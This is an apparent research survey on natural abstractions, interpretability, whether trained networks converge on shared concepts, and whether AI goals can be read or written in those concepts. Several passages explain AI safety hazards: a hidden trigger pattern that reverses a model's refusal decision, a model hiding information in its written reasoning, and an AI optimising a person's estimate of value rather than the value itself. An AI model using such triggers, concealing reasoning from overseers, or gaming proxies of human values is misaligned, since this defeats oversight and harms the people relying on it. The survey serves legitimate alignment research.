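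In November, Anthropic published another test. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, which seem unrelated, and it adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

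This is good evidence for deciding what a part means by its causal effects, since the neuron looks incoherent when judged by its inputs but coherent when judged by its effects. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. A fact is then a summary over a group of neurons, and researchers still have to identify that group.

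The neurons also have practical uses. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen without additional training detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

It is less clear that a small number of neurons is ever enough. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that routes each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9%. They could also use written descriptions of neurons to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random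 text. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary, single-expert models, though only 1.4-fold in one family. inneratom-ai also found that the model Tigges and colleagues used keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, once the count includes an expert that is always on.

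A set of 286,000 readable parts may be a good starting list of variables, but it is not yet a compact summary. The neuron results are the best evidence so far that a network has parts of its own, comparable to patches of space in a gas. They don't show that summaries built from those parts would still hold under another reasonable choice of parts.

### A test of the division

An experiment could settle this for a given network. Researchers would first divide the network in several ways, using rules that don't mention any particular concept: into individual neurons, features from a sparse autoencoder, and clusters of correlated neurons, with random mixtures of neurons as a control. For each division, they would search half the data for the latents that come closest to satisfying mediation and redundancy, always using groups of the same size.

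On the other half, they would measure how many bits of uncertainty about the latents from one division remain once the latents from another are known. They would also set each latent to new values and check whether the others change as predicted. They would have to allow only simple translations between divisions, chosen beforehand, because an unrestricted translation can make a network appear to implement any algorithm that solves its task. The procedure should first give the right answers on the toy systems, reporting agreement for every even split of the 50 cells and disagreement for the two descriptions of the particles.

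If neurons, autoencoder features and clusters all give the same latents and the random mixtures give extra ones, as they did with particle 7, Wentworth is right that a system's structure narrows the choice of division enough. If the random mixtures also give the same latents, the division hardly matters. If the three serious divisions each give different latents with equally small errors, Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection holds for that network, and any list of its concepts has to state which division it came from.

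## Do the summaries hold at finite distances?

People who agree on how to divide a system into parts can still disagree about how far away a summary must remain relevant. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it could reach another galaxy. Chan, Lang and Jenner use this example in *Natural Abstractions* to object that Wentworth's theorems often describe the limit of infinite distance, while most interesting concepts apply at intermediate distances. They ask whether levels of abstraction are clearly separable at those distances or blend gradually into one another.

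If the levels are separate, two minds that work at slightly different distances will keep the same information, but if the levels blend, their concepts will differ slightly. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that none of the theorems they reviewed shows that natural abstractions are discrete.

### A level that begins and ends

In the game of Telephone with four words, the players never got the length of the message wrong, so by the telephone theorem the length is what survives. Real players would sometimes get the length wrong. We can keep the 10% chance of confusing "dish" with "fish" or "cat" with "hat", and add a one-in-a-million chance of confusing "dish" with "cat" or "fish" with "hat". No information then survives in the limit of infinitely many players, so the theorem's summary is empty, but the length is still an excellent summary for anyone a few hundred players down the line.

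The table treats the original length as a latent variable between the first message and a later one. It gives the mediation error, which is the information the two messages share beyond the length, and the redundancy error, which is the uncertainty about the length that remains after hearing only the later message.

| Players from the start | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
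| 1 | 0.53 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000 | 0.99 |

Both errors stay below 0.02 bits from about the 9th player to about the 1,900th. Players in that range should keep only the length, and their exact position makes almost no difference.

Wentworth and Lorell use the term "timescale separation" for a Markov chain in which, after some number of steps T, one component of the state has almost certainly not changed, while the rest is almost independent of its starting value. They expect the unchanged component to be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later, but they offer this as an intuitive example, not a theorem.

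The separation also shows in the chain's transition matrix, which lists the probability of each word following each other word. Each eigenvalue λ of this matrix is the factor by which one pattern in the odds shrinks at every step, so the pattern lasts about −1/ln λ steps. The four eigenvalues here are 1, 0.999998, 0.8 and a number just under 0.8. The pattern that distinguishes long words from short ones has the eigenvalue 0.999998 and lasts 500,000 steps, while the two patterns with eigenvalues near 0.8 last about 4.5. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post that proposes using this method on neural networks, says that the number of eigenvalues before the gap equals the number of groups the chain gets stuck in. Here the gap is between 0.999998 and 0.8, so there are two groups, the long words and the short words. If the eigenvalues have no clear gap, the method gives no reason to trust any particular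 grouping.

### What the other accounts offer at middle distances

Renormalization does not depend on the limit either. Repeated coarse-graining turns the noisy chain into independent coin flips, which describe the chain poorly at any distance where its cells are still correlated. Physicists instead use a different effective description at each scale. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan et al.) proposes to stop coarse-graining a neural network at the scale where someone measures its behaviour, because going further would leave only noise.

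Physicists call the place where a feature becomes relevant or irrelevant a crossover. Some crossovers are sharp, like phase transitions, but many are gradual. For example, a two-dimensional magnet 0.1% away from its critical temperature has a correlation length of roughly a thousand lattice spacings. The critical description works well at distances far below that length, and a simple ordered or disordered one works well far above it. Neither is accurate near it, so the two levels are real but have no exact boundary between them.

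A natural latent's error is defined for a particular choice of parts, whatever the distance between them. The error grows with the number of parts, and grouping them reduces it. For example, in a row of 1,000 patches of metal, once the gear's speed is known, each patch shares 0.001 bits of leftover vibration with the one before it and depends on earlier patches only through that one. If we treat the patches as 1,000 separate parts, these leftovers add up to a mediation error of about one bit. If we group them into two halves, only the two patches at the boundary contribute, and the error is 0.001 bits. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* recommends two or three groups for a similar reason. To show that two agents' latents match, it is enough for each of two or three groups to reveal the latent, which is a much weaker requirement than having every small part reveal it.

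Condensation and causal abstraction need no limit, because whoever lists the observations or outcomes has already settled how far the summary has to reach.

### When the levels blend

Heat in a long steel bar has no preferred intermediate distance. A ripple of temperature one centimetre long fades in about a fifth of a second, a ten-centimetre ripple in about twenty seconds, and a one-metre ripple in about 35 minutes. A wide gap in scale separates the motion of single atoms from the bar's temperature map, but the map itself contains no such gap. It gets blurrier over time, and no degree of blur is more natural than one slightly finer or coarser.

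We can measure how much error this causes with a message of thirty independent bits, where each bit has twice the lifetime of the one before. The lifetimes range from one step to about 500 million. At any distance well inside this range, some bits are nearly intact, some are nearly gone, and several are in between. A summary that keeps the longer-lived bits and drops the others has a total error, mediation plus redundancy, of at least 1.6 bits wherever we put the cutoff. The best total error in the word game was 0.0004 bits.

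The summary can still be useful, because about half the message survives in the middle of the range and 1.6 bits is a small share of that. But it has no privileged cutoff. Each time the distance doubles, the best summary loses roughly one more bit, so the best summaries for two distances that differ by a factor of eight will differ by about three bits. The two-dimensional Ising model at its critical point is a similar physical case, since its correlations fall by the same factor with every doubling of distance.

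 Whether levels are separable depends on the system, and a single object can have both a sharp gap and a continuum.

### Bounding what the summary leaves out

A gap in timescales suggests that the discarded detail can be ignored, but it doesn't limit the harm that the detail could do. Greenspan and co-authors want a guarantee of this kind, which they call separation of scales. Someone first chooses an observable, such as a model's score on a task or whether it refuses a request, and an error budget ε. Separation of scales then means that, once the coarse description is fixed, no perturbation confined to the discarded directions can change the observable by more than ε. If *c* is the summary, *d* and *d*′ are any two settings of the discarded detail, and *f* is the observable, then

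|f(c,d) − f(c,d′)| ≤ ε.

This is a worst-case bound, because it covers every setting of the detail, however unlikely. A weaker, probabilistic bound limits only the average error over the settings that normally occur. Greenspan and co-authors think the probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable and treat the worst-case bound as the ideal.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a network refuses harmful requests and carries out harmless ones, and we summarize its state by whether the request is harmful. We discard the state's components along twenty other directions, each of which is positive or negative at random. One exact pattern of these twenty signs reverses the network's decision.

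The trigger pattern occurs by chance about once in a million requests. The summary predicts the decision with an average error of one in a million and leaves 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about it. A million random tests would have a nearly 40% chance of never hitting the trigger. But the worst-case error is as large as it can be, and someone who knows the trigger can reverse the decision on every request.

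Average bounds work well for a gas, because nobody arranges its molecules, but less well for an AI system, because users can choose its inputs and the system may be able to produce the trigger itself. Greenspan and co-authors worry that a model could hide information in apparently random words of its written reasoning. Their list of ways a scheme can fail also includes features that still matter at large scales after they have shrunk, as dangerously irrelevant couplings do.

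### Errors that average away rare cases

The errors of natural latents are averages too. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped that nearly identical predictions would give nearly identical latents, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that they don't always.

In the counterexample, X₁ is a million random bits sent through a communication channel, and X₂ is the output. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is a constant, and each latent's errors are below a billionth of a bit.

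The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, because 50 matching bits would bring Bob to even odds. Making the message longer increases the difference between the latents without increasing this divergence, so no fixed multiple of the divergence can bound that difference. Each latent is completely wrong in the rare case, but this hardly affects its average error.

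*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent stays approximately natural however we change the weights of a mixture, it is approximately natural for every component. The post's example is a weighted average of several models of share prices, one of which an intern wrote to return random numbers. When the intern's model has a small weight, it hardly affects whether the "market conditions" shared by the other models are approximately natural for the mixture, but raising its weight reveals that they are not natural for the intern's model. This comes closer to a worst-case test, but it covers only the components included in the mixture, and the errors within each component are still averages.

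A different measure of error may help with the proofs. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their midpoint. Under this measure, redrawing a latent from one part alone leaves each error at no more than five times the sum of the original errors. This kind of result had failed before. A reader suggested that the difference arises because the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages over one of the two distributions, so it gives little weight to outcomes that are rare under that one and common under the other. Lorell leaves open which measure is right. Neither would reveal the trigger, since the Jensen–Shannon error in that example is about a millionth of a bit.

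### Looking for levels in real systems

Several measurements could show whether a system has discrete levels:

- Plot the information that two parts share against the distance or time between them. A level appears as a flat stretch and a continuum as a steady decline.
- Calculate the timescales on which patterns fade, and look for gaps between them.
- Perturb the directions that a summary discards, and record the largest change in the chosen observable as well as the average. Greenspan and co-authors propose a check of this kind.
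- Enlarge an interpretability tool's list of features step by step, and see whether features split at a few particular sizes or continually.

The existing results are mixed. Greenspan and co-authors cite gaps in the eigenvalues of networks' kernels as a sign that networks treat many directions as negligible. But *PIRAMID progress and plans* (2026), an update from the research group Principles of Intelligence, refers to power-law spectra in real data, which fall smoothly and have no gap. The recordings from the mouse hippocampus also suggested structure that persists across scales.

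The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders also falls smoothly as the number of features grows. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* reports an earlier finding that a power law plus a constant fits this curve best, so each doubling of the number of features removes about the same fraction of the error above that constant. This smoothness is only weak evidence against discrete levels, because the error is an average over a very large number of features. If each concept split sharply but at a different number of features, the average would still look smooth.

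Synthetic data allow a cleaner test because researchers know the true levels. The PIRAMID team trained a network on a synthetic dataset of clusters within clusters with no characteristic size. They then used linear probes, simple models that predict a variable from the network's activations. The probes recovered the true variables better from the activations than from the raw input, but this advantage shrank for variables that covered larger parts of a cluster. That fits the idea that coarse structure is already easy to read from the input and that most of the network's computation goes to the finer levels. The team leaves open whether natural datasets have such a hierarchy.

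## Do different trained networks arrive at the same concepts?

If a gear's speed is relevant far from the gear no matter who is observing, then two AI systems that learn about gears separately should both acquire a concept of gear speed. If they acquire different concepts and work equally well, relevance at a distance depends on the learner as well as on the world. Researchers can investigate this by training many networks and comparing their internal representations.

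*Natural Abstractions* claims that most cognitive systems learn subsets of one fairly small pool of abstractions. A network can therefore lack a concept without contradicting the claim, but a capable network that relies on information nearly all others discard would be a counterexample. It is not settled which systems the claim covers. In 2023 Wentworth suggested "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which presumably include trained networks and animal brains.

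The accounts of distance predict different kinds of agreement.

| Account | What two networks should share | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Markov blankets | Quantities that survive every layer between the source and both networks | Concepts that mostly track details lost within a few layers |
| Renormalization | Coarse features, but not necessarily fine ones | Agreement on fine detail without agreement on coarse structure |
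| Natural latents | The natural latents of the data they both model | Accurate networks that rarely contain those latents |
| Condensation | Groups of related concepts, but not always single ones | Accurate networks that sort the same data into unrelated groups |

The predictions in the last two rows rest on theorems, so evidence against them can only show that real networks or real data rarely meet the theorems' conditions. Causal abstraction makes no prediction of this kind, because many algorithms can give the same answers.

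### Shared neighbours

The best-known case for convergence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when some learn from images and others from text.

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar inputs usually get similar embeddings. Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others with the closest embeddings in a vision model. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many of the picture's neighbours matched the caption's. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on many tasks agreed more with each other.

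But the score between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

They also gave a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealized world of separate events. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations *a* and *b* occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it assigns them, measured as the dot product of their embeddings, approaches

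log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

The first term is large if the two observations occur together more often than they would by chance, and its average over pairs is a mutual information. If a camera and a writer both record every event one-to-one, these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, so the two networks learn the same similarities.

Someone still has to choose how close in time counts as "together", so the argument takes a distance as an input. Real captions also don't correspond one-to-one with pictures. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what a total solar eclipse looks like, and that it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". When each medium loses something, they expect the information the two share to limit the agreement between networks trained on them.

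### Correcting for chance and for scale

Larger networks can score as more alike without representing inputs more similarly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities of all pairs of inputs at once, and these give unrelated networks a positive score that grows with the length of their embeddings. Researchers also tend to report the highest score between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

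To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times, repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours but not about how far apart inputs are.

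But the neighbours in these experiments weren't very near. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten closest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. In the larger set, the vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model might find captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. Agreement between vision and language models was stable only when the neighbourhood grew with the set so that it always included the nearest 1%.

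Koepke and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of model ranked the distances between all pairs of images in another dataset. The rankings had a correlation of 0.75 when they kept only the three largest directions of variation in each model, and 0.55 when they kept every direction. Each model arranged its fine detail consistently, so the remaining directions were not noise.

This is roughly the pattern that renormalization predicts, and it is compatible with natural latents too. A latent that is redundant across a picture and its caption can contain only information that you could get from either one alone, which usually includes the kind of object but not its pose. The effect of longer captions is harder to explain. They should share more information with the picture, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision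 models. The networks may hold much of the same information but arrange it differently, which would lower these scores and is consistent with the theory of natural latents.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of the disagreement over this question comes from using tests of different strength. Two networks may agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves, or on neighbours but not on the full order. The first kind of difference is harmless, and they prove that it can arise between two simple learners with different training objectives, because each applies its own increasing function to the same underlying relation.

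They also question the correction for chance. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected CKA score still trended with language model size in the same direction as before. They therefore consider it an open question whether networks converge on a global arrangement as well as on neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) claims that networks share a global structure, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This doesn't settle the question, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that networks had in common joined nearest neighbours.

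### Translation without a dictionary

A harder test is to translate one network's embeddings into another's without any examples of matching pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn passages of text into embeddings. Their translator received a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different passages. It learned to map both sets into a common space and back out into either model's space, under three requirements:

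- a translation there and back must return the original embedding;
- another network, trained to spot translations, must be unable to tell them from real embeddings;
- embeddings that were similar before translation must still be similar afterwards.

For pairs of models built on different base networks, the translator's output for a new passage was closest to the correct embedding, out of 8,192, in 82% to 100% of cases. Before translation, the two models' embeddings of the same passage had almost no similarity.

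*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) then showed that a much simpler method works about as well or better. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters and matches clusters across the two models by how similar each is to the other clusters in its own model. It then fits and refines a map that is close to a rotation. The method needed 60,000 samples instead of two million. One model's embeddings are therefore close to a rotated copy of the other's, at least for this kind of text.

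This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the method isn't given the matching pairs. When researchers supply the pairs, a good fit can mean little. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that agreement up to a linear map can be nearly trivial on a finite sample. For example, if each embedding has 4,096 numbers and there are only 1,024 inputs, some linear map will typically turn one network's embeddings into any other set of embeddings. Success on new passages without known pairs rules out this kind of trivial fit.

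However, both sets of training passages came from one collection of Wikipedia text and search questions. On medical records, Jha and colleagues' translator was right only 1% to 60% of the time for models with different base networks. Its accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, which learned partly from images, ranged from near zero to 72%. The results are evidence that text models converge on ordinary text, but much weaker evidence about systems that observe the world in different ways.

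### One task with several solutions

Some tasks have several good solutions. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group composition, which means combining two operations into one, such as finding the single shuffle of a deck that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. *Natural Abstractions* reports that the networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the training data in the same order.

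Adding hours on a clock is a simple example of such a task. On a 12-hour dial, 7 + 8 = 3. One network might add the hours directly. Another might keep only each hour's remainders after division by 3 and by 4, add the two kinds of remainder separately, and look up the hour that has both resulting remainders. Both networks always give the right answer, so they fit the data equally well.

This is evidence against the broad claim that capable systems learn the same abstractions, but not against the theory of natural latents. If all inputs are equally likely, any two of the three operations are independent and together determine the third. Three bits that must contain an even number of 1s have the same structure, and they have no natural latent and no good condensation, so the theory did not predict convergence on this task. It would be a problem for the theory if most of what networks learn were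 like this.

### Features that change with the random seed

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, so the features it finds may depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed between runs and kept the network, the data and the order of the data the same. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output weights both closely matched those of a single feature in the other run.

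Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on a layer of the language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the other eight. Some of those features had clear meanings, so a single run can miss concepts that another finds. Agreement was lower for larger autoencoders and higher with longer training or an older type of autoencoder.

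The result shows that this tool doesn't find a unique list of concepts, even in a single network. It doesn't show that different networks learn different concepts, because all the runs used the same network. Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not the complete list that the network uses. Individual neurons avoid this particular problem because no second training run is needed to identify them.

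Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to see what the unstable features were. They matched features by output weights alone, a looser rule, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the network's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

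Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, although each run divided it differently. Condensation predicts something similar when groups of latents determine each other but single latents don't match. However, the region's effective number of dimensions was about 60% of the total, compared with 80% for the stable features, and two regions that large are bound to overlap a good deal. The result is suggestive, but weaker evidence than a match between small groups would be.

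Researchers have tried several ways to make the features more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. It reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training method increases agreement between seeds, and says an earlier fix appeared to work because its runs had started from the same weights. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that more training data raised stability when 64 or 128 features could be active at once, but that stability stayed near zero with 256.

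Stability is a reasonable requirement for a concept, but it isn't enough. A strongly biased method would find the same wrong features every time, just as the shared starting weights produced agreement without any discovery.

### A shared world or a shared record of it

Networks may learn the same concepts because people made all their training data. Photographs are mostly taken from human height and show human-sized objects that somebody thought worth photographing. Even satellite images have a resolution that engineers chose. On this view, the shared concepts reflect how people record the world, and systems trained on other records would converge on different concepts.

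Shared architecture may also contribute to the similarity between networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to each other (CKA 0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). This is a good reason to distrust a high CKA score between two networks of similar design. Architecture alone seems less able to explain why a vision model's representations of pictures resemble a language model's representations of their captions, or why the resemblance increases as the language model improves.

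All the trained networks in these comparisons learned from data that people collected, so current evidence can't rule out that they agree because of shared data. This is less of a problem for natural latents than it first appears, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem already assumes that Alice and Bob model the same observables. How far the agreement extends is still disputed. Agreement within human data may be enough for people to communicate with AI systems that learned from it, but it isn't enough to show that the concepts are features of the world.

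An experiment could separate the two explanations. One network could learn about a gearbox from video and another from vibration sensors, with different people choosing what to record. If both networks came to represent the gear's speed, and neither represented the quirks of the other's instruments, that would favour the explanation that shared concepts come from the world rather than from how people record it.

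### The same information in an unusable form

Even perfect agreement about information would not show that two networks share a concept, because of Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about functions that are hard to reverse. A one-way permutation is a rule π that pairs every message with a different message of the same length, and is easy to apply but infeasible to undo. Nobody has proved that such rules exist, but much of cryptography depends on functions that appear to be one-way.

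Suppose one network stores a random 256-bit message X and another stores π(X), where π is a permutation of the set of 256-bit messages. Each determines the other, so H(X|π(X)) = 0 and the networks share all 256 bits. Since π only relabels the messages, X and π(X) are one concept by the standard that makes Celsius and Fahrenheit one concept. Yet recovering X from π(X) by trial and error could take 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) attempts. For a suitable π, there is a yes-or-no question about X that the first network can easily answer but the second can answer hardly better than chance.

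The same problem arises in neural networks. If different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, each layer's activations determine the input, even when the weights are random. Every pair of networks would then get a perfect score on mutual information, so convergence measured by information alone is trivial.

The embedding experiments are informative because their results depend on how networks encode information, as well as on what information they encode. The neighbours of X and its scrambled version π(X) would match only by chance, and no rotation would turn one into the other. A nearly linear translation between two text models therefore shows that neither model scrambles the information the other encodes. A low neighbour score doesn't show that information is missing, because scrambling would also lower the score.

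Training probably discourages extreme scrambling, at least of information that the network uses. A network has a limited number of layers to process information, so it performs better if useful information stays in a form that later layers can decode. A different network, or a person, may still be unable to decode it.

### Counting only usable information

One remedy is to count only the information that a limited observer can extract. We first choose a class V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average cost, in bits, at which a predictor from V can forecast Y with no evidence, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest cost when it can see X. The cost of a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The usable information is

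I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains only feasible computations, π(X) has almost no usable information about the hard question, while X has a full bit. Machine learning researchers call this usable information V-information.

The definition solves the encoding problem but doesn't satisfy the data processing inequality. Geiger, Harding and Icard's small network, which checks whether pairs of objects match, shows why. Given two independent fair bits, a linear probe has no usable information about whether they match, because neither bit is evidence on its own and a linear probe can't test whether they are equal. The first two units of the network's next layer are both zero exactly when the bits match, so a linear probe on those units can answer perfectly. Usable information rises from zero to one bit in a single layer, although the layer received no new information.

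The telephone theorem assumes that this can't happen, so it doesn't carry over to limited observers. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents has a similar gap, because it shows that a function from one latent to another exists, but that function may lie outside V. Usable information is also asymmetric. It is easy to compute π(X) from X but not X from π(X), so one network might have access to another's concept but not vice versa. Finally, somebody has to choose V, so two observers with different abilities may disagree about what is relevant even if they agree completely about the physics.

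### Towards a direct test

These experiments compare neighbours, distances, translations or individual features, so they don't test natural latents or condensation directly. None of them tests for variables in a network that satisfy mediation and redundancy, or measures how much a network has to retrieve to answer different queries.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* offers a way to begin such a search. Suppose Λ is computed from *n* observables and has a fixed entropy of *k* bits. The two kinds of error are then

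- total redundancy error: Σ H(Λ|Xᵢ) = nk − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ);
- mediation error: Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + k − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ).

Only the last term in each error depends on which Λ we choose. Among latents of a given size *k*, the one that minimizes both errors is therefore the one for which the information shared with each observable has the largest sum. A larger *k* generally reduces the mediation error and increases the redundancy error, so a researcher could try several sizes and see whether both errors are small at any of them.

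The two 25-cell blocks would be a good first case, because we know their natural latent is the hidden bit. Researchers could train several networks with different architectures and seeds to predict one block from the other, and confirm that the networks predict equally well. They could then search each network for the one-bit variable that best meets the conditions, and check whether a simple probe on one network recovers the variable found in another. If that worked, they could move on to data whose latents nobody knows in advance. If the test failed even on the blocks, that would mean accurate networks can lack a usable form of a concept that the theory says they should share.

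## Can an AI's goals be read or written in these concepts?

If people and AI systems share a concept, developers could use it to write a goal that an AI interprets as they intended, or to look inside a trained AI and read the goal it already has. The two tasks require concepts to be stable in different ways.

| Stability | To write a goal | To read a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Across systems | The developers' concept and the AI's pick out the same things | The AI's concept has a counterpart that people understand |
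| Across further training | The concept keeps its meaning as the AI learns more | A reading stays valid until someone takes another |
| Across new situations | The concept still fits after the AI has changed the world in pursuit of it | The goal found in tests also governs behaviour elsewhere |

Writing a goal is more demanding than reading one, because the AI will act on any difference between its concept and the developers'. A rough reading can still be useful as a warning that people can check in some other way.

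### The pointers problem

People mostly value things they infer, such as other people's happiness, rather than the light and sound that reach their senses. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes how this makes it difficult to get an AI to pursue a person's values. We can write those values as a function u(Λ) of latent variables Λ in the person's model of the world. The person never observes Λ, so they must act on an estimate, E[u(Λ) | what they have seen].

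Suppose an AI tries to learn someone's values by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In some of these worlds a genocide is taking place, but few of the pictures show it. The person ranks only the worlds where mass graves appear in the news low, so the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It has learned what raises the person's estimate of u instead of what raises u itself, which is what the person wants.

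The person could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences. Some actions may not even fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern person's. Watching what people do can't reveal everything they value either, because someone can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

An AI can't always pursue the real thing a person values instead of the person's estimate of it, because the real thing may not exist. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts, for example. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, each latent variable in a person's model corresponds to in the world, and to say what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model also adopts its mistakes, but a more accurate model may contain nothing that the person's values refer to.

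A nearly correct answer may not be good enough. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* bases this on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. Suppose a measure of value is right about all but one in a million plans, and the exceptions are bad plans that score higher than any good one. An AI that takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 random plans will choose a bad one about 0.1% of the time. If it takes the highest-scoring of ten million, it will do so more than 99.99% of the time.

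### Applying the translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem gives one precise meaning to "correspond". If the AI's latent mediates between two parts of the world, and the person's latent is redundant across the same parts, then the AI's latent determines the person's to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. We could then recover the person's concept from the AI's, no matter how much the rest of their models differed. How much this helps with goals depends on the theorem's assumptions.

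The theory requires the person and the AI to make the same predictions about the two parts, but a more capable AI will predict many things better. A reader of the paper hoped for a version that tolerates small disagreements. With such a version, even a superintelligence would need a counterpart to human concepts wherever people predict nearly as well as it does. Wentworth and Lorell's example of the million-bit message shows that this is false in general, because two models can make nearly identical predictions with completely different latents. One of them replied that a version based on the lengths of computer programs does tolerate such disagreements.

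Another reader suggested a use for the theorem when predictions do agree. People could send the AI to observe something they can't see, then work out the value of their own concept from the AI's updated latent. With exact latents this works whatever the AI finds, but with approximate ones it can fail when the evidence is surprising. An error of ε bits is an average, so after an observation that had probability *p*, the remaining uncertainty can be as large as ε/*p*. If ε is 0.001 bits, a one-in-a-thousand observation could leave one bit of uncertainty.

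The two must also divide the world into the same parts, and the AI's latent must explain all the dependence between those parts. The second requirement applies only to the AI's own probabilities, so nobody has to prove that the parts really are independent given the latent. But developers still have to find the variable inside the AI that explains this dependence.

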